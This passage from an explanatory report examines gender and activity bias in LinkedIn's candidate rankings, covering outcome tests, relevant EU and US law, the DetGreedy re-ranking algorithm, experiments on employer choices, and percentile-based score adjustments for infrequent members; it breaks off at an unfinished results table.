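The researchers cannot observe qualification directly, so they infer it from what happens after the model makes its choice. This is called an outcome test, and it comes from Gary Becker's work on the economics of discrimination in the 1950s. Comparing group averages would not work, because they can differ even when an employer applies the same rule to both groups. The researchers show this with an invented employer who hires everyone with at least a 0.6 chance of doing well. The people hired from one group have an average chance of 0.75 and those from the other 0.78, because the second group has more very strong candidates. The test therefore compares the weakest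 person hired from each group, who has a 0.6 chance in both.

A ranker has no single cut-off, because any change in score can change a candidate's place. For rankers, Yu and Saint-Jacques therefore compare people at each level of the score. If men go on to better outcomes than women with the same score, the model has underestimated the men.

They tried this on an old version of InstaJob, a LinkedIn feature that notifies members of new jobs. The model's label was 0 if the member didn't apply, 1 if they applied and got the recruiter's attention, and an undisclosed value between 0 and 1 if they applied and the recruiter took no notice. At the same score, men had better outcomes than women. Correcting the scores would have sent 17% more notifications to men and 22% fewer to women. The total outcome the model was built to maximise would have risen by less than 1%, because people near the cut-off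 rarely applied.

In an old version of LinkedIn's feature that suggests people to connect with, the model underestimated women. Correcting it would have moved women up an average of 0.43 places and men down 0.37. LinkedIn has since retired both versions.

### Bias in the model and bias in its users

Yu and Saint-Jacques count a model as biased only if it underestimates one group's outcomes relative to another's. They use "human bias" for bias in how people choose among the options they have. For example, women may hold back from applying for jobs they could get, and recruiters may favour men among applicants. They don't count differences between groups in preferences or qualifications as either kind of bias.

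They separate the two problems because each needs a different remedy. LinkedIn can correct biased scores directly, but new scores won't make a woman more confident or a recruiter less prejudiced. For those problems they suggest changes to the product, such as telling job seekers when they are among the top 10% of applicants, or displaying experience and education more prominently than names and photos.

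The separation helps to find real errors. The model described earlier has no data on gender, so it underestimates the interest of a keen woman who sends five applications, a number that would suggest only half-hearted interest from a man. The test would detect this error because women would go on to better outcomes than men with the same score.

But people's behaviour is also what the model learns to predict, so the two kinds of bias are hard to separate. Suppose men and women apply for 10% of the jobs InstaJob tells them about, and recruiters pay attention to 40% of the men's applications and 30% of the women's purely out of prejudice. If an application counts as 1 when it gets attention and 0.5 when it is ignored, the average outcome is 0.070 for men and 0.065 for women. A model that scores women lower would then be accurate, and it would pass the test for bias.

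### Who counts as qualified?

Yu and Saint-Jacques define qualification by the outcome the model predicts, so the test depends on which outcome that is. If the model predicts replies, the person more likely to reply counts as better qualified.

In the earlier example of 100 male and 100 female electricians, the two groups were equally interested in the job, but fewer women read the recruiter's message, so 30 men and 20 women replied positively.

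| | Men's score | Women's score | Men's positive replies | Women's positive replies | Result of the outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker that predicts replies | 0.30 | 0.20 | 30% | 20% | No bias |
| Ranker that scores both groups alike | 0.25 | 0.25 | 30% | 20% | Bias against men |

The women are as skilled and as interested as the men, but when replies are the label, the ranker that treats them equally fails LinkedIn's test. To pass, it would have to rank women lower.

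Helen and Dean would do no better, because a ranker could place them far below an equally skilled accountant who replies every day and still pass the test, as long as its predictions were accurate.

Yu and Saint-Jacques acknowledge that recruiters would disagree about who is qualified, and they say their paper doesn't address whether a model's objective is itself fair. Their result is therefore narrower than LinkedIn's aim. The test can show that a model predicts its label equally well for women and men, but someone still has to decide whether the label fairly measures qualification.

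LinkedIn has used more than one definition of "qualified". Under the gender correction it introduced in 2018, everyone who matches the recruiter's search criteria counts as qualified. By that definition Helen, Dean and Marta are as qualified as anyone else in the results, however rarely they reply. The definition is crude, but it is closer to what most people mean by "qualified" than a prediction of who will answer a message.

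### What job seekers, recruiters and employers call fair

Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 people: ten Jobindex recruiters, 16 other Jobindex employees, nine job seekers and people from five employers. Almost all put qualifications first. Many added that, among qualified people, characteristics such as age and gender should make no difference. One recruiter said, "you can be contacted with a job, if you have the qualifications".

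Kaya and Bogers combined these answers into a definition of fairness, under which all qualified candidates for a job should have the same chance of being shown to recruiters, hearing from them, or applying, regardless of characteristics such as gender and age. Taken literally, this definition is violated whenever ranking by responsiveness puts one of two equally qualified people above the other.

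The interviewees disagreed about what makes someone qualified. One Jobindex sales manager wanted to include personality, and another employee wanted to include fit with the company's culture. Kaya and Bogers leave open who should decide. They also warn that qualifications can reflect past inequality, since women may have had fewer chances to gain the experience that employers ask for.

Some answers support ranking people by responsiveness. One recruiter said that fairness includes not wasting candidates' time, and job seekers commonly agreed. But the recruiter meant jobs for which the candidate would never get an interview. Contacting Helen about a job that suits her wouldn't waste her time, even if she took three weeks to answer.

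Others described how the order of a list affects who gets a chance. A Jobindex HR manager said she starts at the top and finds 30 qualified people, so those on the second page miss out even if they are just as good. Interviewees were also asked to imagine a search for a highly paid IT manager that showed only men at the top. Some found the list unacceptable, while others assumed that the men were better qualified or that the search terms explained the result. None of the recruiters considered whether they would notice such a skew.

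Jobindex staff who deal with employers also said that some companies preferred not to hire women with small children, or women who might soon take maternity leave. Such a woman may rank low because she has little time to spend online, and then face this prejudice if a recruiter finds her anyway.

The interviews are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is. Jobindex employed 26 of the 40 people interviewed and one of the two researchers, and seven of the nine job seekers were men. The researchers asked about fairness in hiring generally, and their scenarios concerned skewed lists and company size, not ranking people by how likely they are to respond.

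### Does the law cover people who never applied?

EU law covers software that ranks candidates, though the most specific rules are not yet in force. The AI Act classes software for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. The European Commission's web page of examples, *Employment*, includes a tool that searches professional sites, job boards and an agency's own CV database and draws up a shortlist, which can include people who have not applied for anything. It also lists software that ranks self-employed workers for customers and software that ranks job seekers for an employment agency's vacancies.

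In one example, a company's scheduling software ranks workers partly by how often they accept or decline shifts, a measure close to responsiveness, and lowers the priority of anyone who turns down certain offers. The Commission treats this as high-risk too, but under the category for managing workers rather than recruiting them.

The examples are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree. The Commission published draft guidelines on the subject on 19 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that American and British companies may also have to comply if they use AI to assess candidates based in the EU.

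The EU's rules for high-risk AI in hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026). The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will require providers to look for, prevent and correct biases that could lead to discrimination, but they won't ban ranking by responsiveness.

The Commission's examples may leave a gap, because software that ranks vacancies for a job seeker falls outside the hiring category if only the job seeker sees the results and the employer has no control over it. Yet the jobs people see affect what they apply for, and so what a platform records about them. It isn't clear whether LinkedIn's job recommendations fall outside the category, because employers can pay to promote vacancies there.

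EU discrimination law already covers this early stage of hiring. In the Feryn case of 2008, the Court of Justice held that a Belgian company discriminated when its director said publicly that it would not hire immigrants, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. A candidate passed over because of a ranking would find it much harder to bring a case, since there would be no public statement to cite.

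New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use automated tools to screen candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year and tell candidates about the tool. Under the city's rules, a candidate is someone who has applied for a specific job, so an employer that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply is not screening candidates. The people whom auditors found in LinkedIn's results from New York State would not have counted as candidates merely for appearing there.

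The US federal law concept of disparate impact fits activity gaps well. Disparate impact is discrimination in which a neutral practice excludes one group more than another and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. In the invented example of 500 men and 500 women, women reached the top 100 at 63% of the men's rate, below the 80% that federal agencies have long used as a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. However, the rule compares people who applied, and these women had not.

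The government has also largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact the lowest possible enforcement priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close complaints that relied on it. The order didn't repeal the law, so workers can still sue on their own.

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that many large employers use to handle applications, is the best-known example. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that companies using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must face claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She has not decided whether Workday discriminated,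 and the company denies it.

Two parts of the ruling could matter for rankings based on activity. Lin let a claim proceed that the software uses gaps in employment history as an indirect sign of disability. A lawyer could make a similar argument about gaps in logins, since illness can keep people off a platform as well as out of work. She also ruled that California law can protect applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters there. That reasoning could also apply to LinkedIn, which is based in California.

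Mobley's case against Workday won't settle what rights people have if they never applied for a job, because he applied for every job in dispute. Federal law forbids an employment agency to refuse to refer someone for a job because of race or sex, whether or not the person applied. In 2024, Judge Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but let the case continue on the basis that it acted as the employers' agent. The employment agency argument may work better against LinkedIn or Indeed, because a platform that finds candidates for employers looks more like an agency than one that only screens applicants.

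California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, come closer to covering skipped candidates. They apply to software that helps make employment decisions, including software that targets job adverts at particular groups, and to companies that recruit on an employer's behalf. The state's regulations normally define an applicant as someone who has applied or asked to be considered, but they also protect people who can prove that discrimination deterred them from applying. That would be hard to prove for someone who never heard about the job.

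### May a platform use gender or race to correct a ranking?

The answer depends on whether the platform uses the data to measure a gap or to change the order of candidates. Measuring a gap is safer, and some rules depend on it. New York's audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity. In California, an employer's testing for bias can count as evidence if someone sues.

In the EU, race is harder to use than gender, even for measurement. Data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category that companies normally may not process, while gender is ordinary personal data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this permission to companies that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

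The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new Article 4a, under which a company may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company may not pass the data on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

That suits a one-off audit better than a permanent correction. A platform that reordered the results of every search by race would need reliable data on candidates' race for as long as the correction ran, and names proved a poor guide to race in the LinkedIn audit.

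A platform's right to process candidates' data does not give it the right to favour some of them. The Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for women over equally qualified men in Kalanke (1995), but accepted a preference in Marschall (1997) because it left room for a man's individual circumstances. The closest case to a ranking is probably Badeck (2000), in which the Court accepted a guarantee of interviews for qualified women in fields where they were under-represented, since a place on the first page, like an interview, offers a chance at a job rather than the job itself. But these cases concerned public employers following legislation, not a private platform applying its own policy.

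In the United States, reordering candidates by race or sex is legally riskier. Since 1991, Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, has forbidden changing the results of employment-related tests because of race or sex when selecting or referring candidates. LinkedIn's correction moves some members up the list and others down based on their inferred gender. A man moved from 25th to 26th place, and so off the first page, could argue that the law forbids this. LinkedIn could answer that a search ranking is not a test, and that the correction only keeps the list's gender mix close to that of the people who match the search.

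Older Supreme Court decisions offer platforms some support. In Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987), the Court let a California county consider sex as one factor in promoting a woman to a job that no woman had held. But the county was an employer with a plan to open such jobs to women, and the decision came before the 1991 ban.

Under the reasoning of Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), a platform would face less legal risk by reducing the weight of responsiveness for all candidates than by keeping the weight and moving women up afterwards. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. It added that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before they give it.

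## What does re-ranking results to match the qualified pool achieve?

Re-ranking can make a group's share of the top results almost equal to its share of the qualified pool. LinkedIn has done this for women and men since 2018, and its own test found no measurable harm to recruiters. But re-ranking moves up the women whom the ranker already scored highest, so a woman who rarely logs in gains little, and one whose profile never matched the search gains nothing. In an experiment with people playing employers, re-ranking made them much more likely to pick a woman first, but they picked only slightly more women overall.

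### How LinkedIn fills the list

LinkedIn re-ranks results to match the gender mix of the qualified pool, which its search engine recalculates for each search. According to Recruiter's *LinkedIn launches new tools and upgrades products* (2018), a trade magazine report on the launch, a search that matches 6,500 engineers, 40% of them women, should show 40% women on each page, or 10 of the 25 names. The method doesn't aim for equal numbers of men and women. MIT Technology Review updated its article to make this clear, replacing an "even" distribution with a "representative" one.

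An algorithm called DetGreedy (for "deterministic greedy") then builds the list from the top, one place at a time. Let p be a group's target share and k the number of the place. Among the first k names, the group should have at least p × k people, rounded down, and at most p × k people, rounded up. DetGreedy fills each place by two rules:

- If a group would otherwise fall below its minimum, the place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate.
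- If no group would, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

Suppose half of a pool are women. The ranker gives the top four men scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80, and the top four women 0.84, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.60. Ranked by score, the first four candidates are three men and one woman. Women have 25% of the places against a target of 50%, so their skew is ln(0.25/0.50), or −0.69. DetGreedy fills the four places differently.

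| Place | Minimum and maximum for each gender | Best remaining candidates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | Man 0.90, woman 0.84 | Man, who has the higher score |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | Man 0.88, woman 0.84 | Woman, because women are below their minimum |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | Man 0.88, woman 0.78 | Man, who has the higher score |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | Man 0.85, woman 0.78 | Woman, because women are below their minimum |

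The list now runs man, woman, man, woman, and both genders have a skew of 0. The woman who scored 0.78 has moved into the top four and the man who scored 0.85 has dropped to fifth, which lowers the top four's average score from 0.868 to 0.850.

Scores still decide every place that the minimums leave open. With these scores, a man takes each odd-numbered place. A page of 25 would show 13 men and 12 women, with a man directly above each woman, so women would get slightly less exposure even though the numbers are nearly equal. Behzad and colleagues' 2025 audit found women still under-represented at the top of LinkedIn's results. They add that the top few places often can't match the qualified pool exactly. Among the first three names, for example, a group's share can only be zero, a third, two thirds or all.

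LinkedIn re-ranks candidates twice, once after each of its two rankers. The first re-ranking matters because only the top candidates go on to the second ranker, and anyone cut can't come back. The re-ranking algorithm, DetGreedy, counts people and compares scores without learning from data, although MIT Technology Review described the correction as another AI program.

### What LinkedIn's own test found

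LinkedIn's engineers summarise a list by its MinSkew, the lowest skew of any group. In the score-ordered example, men have a skew of 0.41 and women −0.69, so the MinSkew is −0.69.

For three weeks in 2018, Geyik and colleagues ran an experiment on hundreds of thousands of LinkedIn Recruiter users. A random half saw re-ranked results, and the rest saw candidates in score order.

| | Score order | Re-ranked |
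|---|---|---|
| Searches with a gender-representative list | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages recruiters sent | – | Within 1%, not significant |
| Messages candidates accepted | – | Within 1%, not significant |

LinkedIn then gave the re-ranked results to all Recruiter users worldwide.

A skew of −0.011 means that the worse-off gender had about 99% of its target share, which is about as close as possible because the number of candidates must be a whole number. If women are 30.5% of a pool, for example, the closest the top 100 can get is 30 or 31 women. With 30, women have a skew of −0.017, and with 31, men have a skew of −0.007. Geyik and colleagues don't explain why 5% of searches still failed, though they mention that a list can run out of candidates from one group.

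The result for messages is reassuring, but it can't rule out a small loss. In an evenly split pool, a skew of −0.259 means about 39 places in the top 100 instead of 50, so re-ranking would replace about 11 names in 100. If the newcomers accepted messages 10% less often than the people they replaced, and recruiters wrote to everyone on the list equally often, total accepted messages would fall by only about 1%, which the test could easily have missed. The result does show that representative lists didn't cause recruiters a large loss. This weakens the case for weighting predicted responsiveness heavily, at least for the candidates whom re-ranking moved.

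LinkedIn published the total number of messages but didn't break it down by gender. The experiment therefore shows that women appeared more evenly in the results, but not that more recruiters wrote to them. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) makes the same criticism and reports an experiment to fill the gap.

### Why LinkedIn corrected the output and not the model

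Geyik and colleagues give practical reasons for correcting LinkedIn's finished list rather than changing the training data or the way the model is trained. The same correction works with any model, so engineers don't have to redo it each time they replace one. Other rules, such as removing people who already work at the recruiter's company, change the list after the model has scored it and could undo an earlier correction. A separate component is also easier to add to an existing system than a new training method. The engineers had found bias hard to remove earlier in the process, and describe re-ranking as a "fail-safe" that can run alongside improvements to the data or the model.

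They preferred fixed proportions to a statistical test because proportions are easier to explain. If 40% of a city's sales associates are women, about 40% of the candidates a recruiter sees in the results will be women.

The drawback of re-ranking is that it doesn't change the scores. If the ranker underestimates women's interest because they log in less, it will keep doing so, and only the gender mix of the list will improve.

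In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) treat re-ranking to match the qualified pool as a "product equity" measure. It adds to the requirement that a model score equally qualified people alike but doesn't replace it.

The same list can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the scores in the worked example accurately predict who will reply. The re-ranked list matches the pool, but a man with a score of 0.85 loses fourth place to a woman with 0.78 because of his gender. When a model treats groups unequally, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues want engineers to first try corrections that don't use demographic data. DetGreedy needs such data, which also creates a legal risk.

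Not every platform re-ranks its results. Monster told MIT Technology Review in 2021 that it doesn't correct its recommendations the way LinkedIn does. Instead, it tries to sign up people from varied backgrounds and relies on employers to report whether the candidates they got were representative.

### Less active women still rank below more active women

DetGreedy never changes the order within a gender, so the woman ranked last among the women stays last among them. In the invented search with 500 men and 500 women who are all equally qualified, 200 of the men and 125 of the women are active, and the ranker lists active people first. The active women therefore benefit first from re-ranking, and the 375 inactive women stay behind them.

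| | Chance of a place in the top 100, score order | Chance after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Active men | 31% | 25% |
| Active women | 31% | 40% |
| Inactive men | 0% | 0% |
| Inactive women | 0% | 0% |
| All men | 12.3% | 10% |
| All women | 7.7% | 10% |

The list now satisfies equal opportunity for women and men. But the whole gain goes to active women, who already had the same chance as active men. The 375 inactive women, whose absence caused the gap, still have no chance of reaching the top 100. The highest-ranked of them moves from around place 326 to around place 252, or from page 14 to page 11.

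Helen, an accountant, wants a new job but opens LinkedIn once a month because she looks after her father. If women are under-represented in a search, re-ranking moves all of them up, but Helen stays behind every woman with a higher response score, including less qualified ones. An active man now has a lower chance of being shown to employers than an equally qualified and equally active woman.

Re-ranking could still narrow the activity gap over time. In the earlier feedback-loop example, where some unlisted people gave up after each search, a list of 75 men and 25 women raised men's share of active candidates from 61.5% to 66.5% over ten rounds. With 50 men and 50 women on the list, a larger fraction of the active women is listed, so a smaller fraction gives up, and men's share falls to 57.3% after ten rounds.

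This assumes that being listed keeps people on the site, and there is some evidence against it. Behzad and colleagues cite simulations of features that suggest new connections, in which common corrections for equal exposure widened the gap in network size over time. Nobody has published data on what happened to women's activity on LinkedIn after 2018.

### The target depends on who is in the pool

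When 100 of the 500 women in the example left a skill off their profiles, the target for women fell from 50% to 44%. DetGreedy would then put 44 or 45 women in the top 100, no matter how well the women score.

DetGreedy's maximum for each group can even work against women. If the ranker had scored the remaining women highly enough to put 50 of them in the top 100, DetGreedy would remove at least five, because 50 would exceed women's share of the incomplete pool. Because of the missing profiles, women would lose places they had in the uncorrected ranking.

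The correction can't detect this, because it has no count of qualified people outside the results. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe a different remedy, telling recruiters when women are under-represented in a search and suggesting additional skills or broader criteria. Behzad and colleagues saw no such message during their searches, though they used the cheaper version of the product.

The target also depends on knowing which candidates are women. LinkedIn counts candidates by inferred gender, and mistakes weaken the correction. Suppose that in the invented search, the platform mislabels the same percentage of women and men, whether or not they are active. Some men then take places meant for women, and those men are disproportionately active.

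| People with the wrong label | Women in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 5% | 48 |
| 28% | 41 |
| No re-ranking at all | 38 |

The LinkedIn auditors' name-based labels were wrong about 5% of the time for gender and about 28% of the time for race. When 5% of labels are wrong, re-ranking recovers about four fifths of the places women lost, but when 28% are wrong, it recovers less than a fifth.

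Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, found the same problem in simulations and three real datasets. They took another algorithm from LinkedIn's paper and gave it demographic labels with the error rates of five real inference tools, four that used names and one that used faces. Because of these errors, the re-ranked lists were often much closer to the original ranking than to the one accurate labels would have produced. In some cases, re-ranking harmed groups that the original list had not disadvantaged. They advise against using inferred labels for re-ranking unless the inferences are extremely accurate. Name-based gender labels may be accurate enough in countries like the United States, but race labels based on names alone are not.

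### Correcting for more than gender

A platform might want to correct for gender and age together, since older women may be less visible than either older men or younger women. That would create at least four groups, and with that many, DetGreedy can no longer guarantee every group its minimum representation.

Suppose the target is 35% younger women, 35% younger men, 15% older women and 15% older men, and that the two highest scores belong to an older man and an older woman. Every group's minimum is zero for the first two places, so DetGreedy gives them to these two candidates. By the third place, the minimum for younger women and for younger men is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, rounded down to one each. Only one place is left in the top three, so DetGreedy can't meet both minimums.

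Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy can't miss a minimum with two or three groups, and use an example to show that it can with four. The harm in that example is small because the group that misses out gets the next place. In their simulations of a million searches for each number of groups from two to ten, DetGreedy missed its minimums more often as the number of groups grew, but it still produced far more representative lists than ranking by score.

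The researchers also designed DetConstSort, an algorithm that always meets the minimums. When a group's minimum rises, it adds that group's next candidate and moves that person up past lower-scoring candidates, as long as nobody falls below their lowest allowed position. LinkedIn had to handle only gender, so it chose DetGreedy, which was simpler and followed the scores more closely in the simulations. A platform that wanted to combine gender with age could use DetConstSort, but it would also need to know its members' ages.

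### Small pools and the role of chance

LinkedIn's rule requires an almost exact match in every search. The alternative is to re-rank a list only when it differs from its pool by more than chance would explain. *hyperFA*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of this approach for small pools.

An older test assumes that if 30% of candidates are women, each place in the list has a 30% chance of going to a woman, whoever is already on the list. But filling a list is more like drawing names from a hat, where each draw changes the chances for the next. With ten applicants, three of them women, the first place has a 30% chance of going to a woman. If the first two places go to one woman and one man, two of the remaining eight applicants are women, so the chance for the third place is 25%.

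The two models produce nearly the same results in a large pool, but they diverge once the list covers more than about 10% of the candidates or a group has very few members. A page of 25 names covers more than 10% of any pool under 250, and several of the auditors' LinkedIn searches returned fewer than 200 people.

Suppose 30 of the 100 people in a pool are women and 11 of them are in the top 50, where 15 would be proportional. Chance would produce 11 or fewer women 14% of the time under the coin-toss model and 6% of the time under the names-in-a-hat model. A platform that investigates any result with a probability below 10% would flag this list only with the newer names-in-a-hat test.

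A list checked at every cut-off is more likely to fail by chance, so the researchers use thousands of simulated random lists to set a stricter threshold. If a list still fails, their method changes as few positions as possible. It also keeps the order within each group, so, like DetGreedy, it does not move the least active women above other women.

The researchers tried their test on university students ranked by grades. In one group, women were so concentrated in the higher places that men filled about the last 30%. The newer test flagged this, but the older one did not. This confirms that the choice of test matters, but it is not evidence about recruiters or activity.

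Statistical tests suit a single decision, such as drawing up one shortlist, better than a platform that runs millions of searches. A small shortfall can pass the test every time and still add up. If women got 14 of the top 50 places instead of 15 in each of a thousand searches, no single list would look suspicious, but women would lose a thousand places. A modest activity gap would produce this kind of small, steady shortfall. A platform would have to test many searches together to find it, or enforce proportions in each search, as LinkedIn does.

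### Do employers choose differently?

Sühr and colleagues collected three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire workers for odd jobs. The lists were for moving, event staffing and shopping. Each had seven men and three women, and the researchers deliberately chose lists in which women ranked low. They recruited 1,079 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to act as employers. Each participant saw all three lists and picked four workers from each in order of preference.

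Participants saw the workers in TaskRabbit's order, in random order or in a re-ranked order. The table shows the percentage of the workers they picked who were women.

| | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first pick | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing, first pick | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping, first pick | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Moving, all four picks | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
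| Event staffing, all four picks | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, all four picks | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking nearly tripled the share of women among first picks for the moving job. Over all four picks, the gains were 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points, or at most one extra woman for every five participants. An employer who hires one person would therefore choose differently much more often than one who shortlists four. Random ordering also produced at least half of the increase in women's share of first picks, so much of the benefit came from no longer placing women near the bottom.

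The effect of re-ranking depended on the workers' profiles. In one list, employers could see that the men had been far more active, with a median of 388 completed tasks against 41 for the women. Averaged over the three jobs, re-ranking this list raised women's share of the four picks by 4.2 points, to about 22%, although women were 30% of the names. In a second list, women and men had similar records but all the women started at the bottom, and re-ranking raised women's share by 6.7 points. In the third list, women had profiles as good as the men's or better. Participants already picked them more than 40% of the time, and re-ranking added about one point. These comparisons are exploratory, since only about 60 people saw each combination of list, job and order.

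Re-ranking therefore helps least when employers have their own reason to prefer active candidates. LinkedIn's newest hiring agent shows recruiters how receptive each candidate is likely to be. A recruiter who looks at this estimate could pass over the women whom the re-ranker moved up.

Employers' ideas about gender also persisted. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers swapped the genders, so each list had three men and seven women with otherwise identical profiles. With re-ranking, men in the minority got 30.9% of the picks for the moving job, and women in the minority got 28.5%. For event staffing and shopping, women in the minority did four to five percentage points better than men in the minority. The researchers found no sign that re-ranking itself worked better for either gender.

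Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about LinkedIn. The re-ranked lists put women in places 2, 4 and 6. With the 42% target for women that Sühr and colleagues report, LinkedIn's published algorithm would have put them in places 3, 5 and 8, so the experiment tested a somewhat stronger correction. The participants were not recruiters and had no job to fill. They also knew they were in a study, and some wrote that they had deliberately balanced women and men, which real employers may do less often.

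Other differences suggest that the effect on LinkedIn could be larger. All ten workers fitted on one screen, so even the last was easy to see, while a LinkedIn search can run to dozens of pages. Recruiters at Jobindex told Kaya and Bogers that they expect candidates near the top to be more relevant, so a high rank does more than make a candidate easier to see. If LinkedIn still has the data from its 2018 experiment, it could measure the effect better than any simulation by counting how many messages women received from recruiters in each half of the test.

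## Can scores be adjusted so that less active people are not marked down?

Scores can be adjusted for activity, and LinkedIn has done this in its connection suggestions, though its published tests do not cover recruiters' searches. LinkedIn compared people with others who were about as active, and infrequent members received almost 6% more invitations, with no significant loss to frequent members. The method needs no data on gender or race, but it helps women or older people only to the extent that low activity lowers their scores. Simulations suggest that similar corrections slow the growth of gaps in network size but do not stop it.

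### Why connection suggestions matter for hiring

Recruiter Lite limits recruiters to candidates within three links of them, so candidates with few connections are within reach of fewer recruiters. Many connections begin with People You May Know, a feature that suggests members to connect with. It accounted for more than half of all connections, according to LinkedIn's *(A Few) Key Lessons Learned Building Recommender Systems For Large-scale Social Networks* (2012). That figure is old, but the feature still reaches hundreds of millions of people.

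Many inactive members have less than a tenth of the connections of an average active member, according to *Optimizing for Member Value in an Edge Building Marketplace* (Acharya, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a paper by LinkedIn engineers.

*Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (Friedberg, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes the four models the feature used to rank candidates. One estimated the chance that the viewer would invite the candidate. The others estimated whether the candidate would accept, how much the two would interact, and how much the candidate would use LinkedIn afterwards. A candidate who rarely logged in could lose points on the last three.

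The first model is trained on past suggestions to predict whether the viewer sent an invitation, and infrequent members are under-represented in those suggestions. The feature also favoured people who were already popular. In an announcement quoted by Social Media Today, LinkedIn said that influencers, senior executives and recruiters from big companies were among those who got a very large number of requests.

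### Comparing people with their own group

Nandy and colleagues left the model alone and changed its scores afterwards, in three steps:

1. Divide members into infrequent and frequent.
2. For each group, collect the past suggestions that succeeded, meaning that the viewer sent an invitation, and sort them by score.
3. Replace each new candidate's score with the share of their own group's successful cases that scored the same or lower.

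Suppose an infrequent member scores 0.30 and a frequent member scores 0.55. If 80% of successful infrequent members scored 0.30 or less, and 80% of successful frequent members scored 0.55 or less, both candidates get an adjusted score of 0.80 and rank equally.

The aim is a version of equal opportunity for ranked lists. For any score t and any two groups a and b:

P(score ≤ t | group a, success) = P(score ≤ t | group b, success)

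The condition is that people who would get an invitation have the same spread of scores in both groups, so they have the same chance of ranking high. This holds at every cut-off, which matters because viewers stop scrolling at different points.

LinkedIn's final score was 99% adjusted score and 1% original score. Giving the adjusted score less weight would weaken the correction. LinkedIn adjusted scores only for each viewer's top 100 candidates, so the method did nothing for anyone whose original score ranked them lower.

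The invented search, in which 200 of 500 men and 125 of 500 women are active, shows how this differs from re-ranking by gender with DetGreedy.

| Chance of a place in the top 100 | Score order | Re-ranked by gender | Percentiles by activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active men | 31% | 25% | 10% |
| Active women | 31% | 40% | 10% |
| Inactive men | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Inactive women | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Both corrections produce a list with 50 women, but only the percentiles help the inactive ones. The cost is that about two thirds of the names on the list now belong to people who rarely log in. (The last column assumes that LinkedIn adjusts the whole pool and not just the first 100 names.)

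### Allowing for a candidate's place in the list

A candidate near the bottom of the list may not be invited because the viewer never read that far. The data therefore contains too few successful cases with low scores, which makes the percentiles wrong.

Nandy and colleagues correct this by giving more weight to invitations from lower places. They count each invitation 1/w times, where w is the chance that someone who would get an invitation in first place would also get one in that lower place. If w is 0.5 in third place, an invitation from there counts double.

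Suppose 100 infrequent members got invitations. Sixty scored above 0.30 and were in first place, while 40 scored 0.30 or less and were in third. Without weights, a score of 0.30 is at the 40th percentile. With weights that count each third-place member twice, it moves up to the 57th percentile (80 out of 140).

To find w, a platform could shuffle its suggestions at random, but viewers would get worse suggestions. Nandy and colleagues instead compare neighbouring places, allow for the difference in scores between them, and multiply the results down the list. Friedberg and colleagues used past LinkedIn experiments, some of which had moved candidates up or down for reasons unrelated to how much the viewer wanted to invite them. They found that moving up one place raised the chance of an invitation by 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points.

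That range can't hold for a whole list. In their simplest model, the chance starts at about 19% and falls by 3.8 points per place, so it would reach zero by about the fifth place. The result is good evidence that position matters a lot near the top, but poor evidence of its effect further down.

The correction also assumes that attention falls at the same rate for every candidate as viewers scroll. If it falls faster for sparse profiles, less active members' successes need a larger weight than the method gives them. Friedberg and colleagues think the effect of position probably differs between groups of members.

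### The equalized-odds variant

Equal opportunity covers only people who got an invitation. **Equalized odds** also requires the spread of scores to match among people who didn't get one.

A simple conversion to percentiles can't generally meet both conditions. The variant therefore divides the scores into intervals and moves some candidates to other intervals at random, with probabilities chosen to meet both conditions while changing the scores as little as possible. So two people with the same score and the same level of activity can end up in different intervals.

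### What happened when LinkedIn tried it

LinkedIn tested both methods on live traffic, after preparing them with two weeks of data.

| | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
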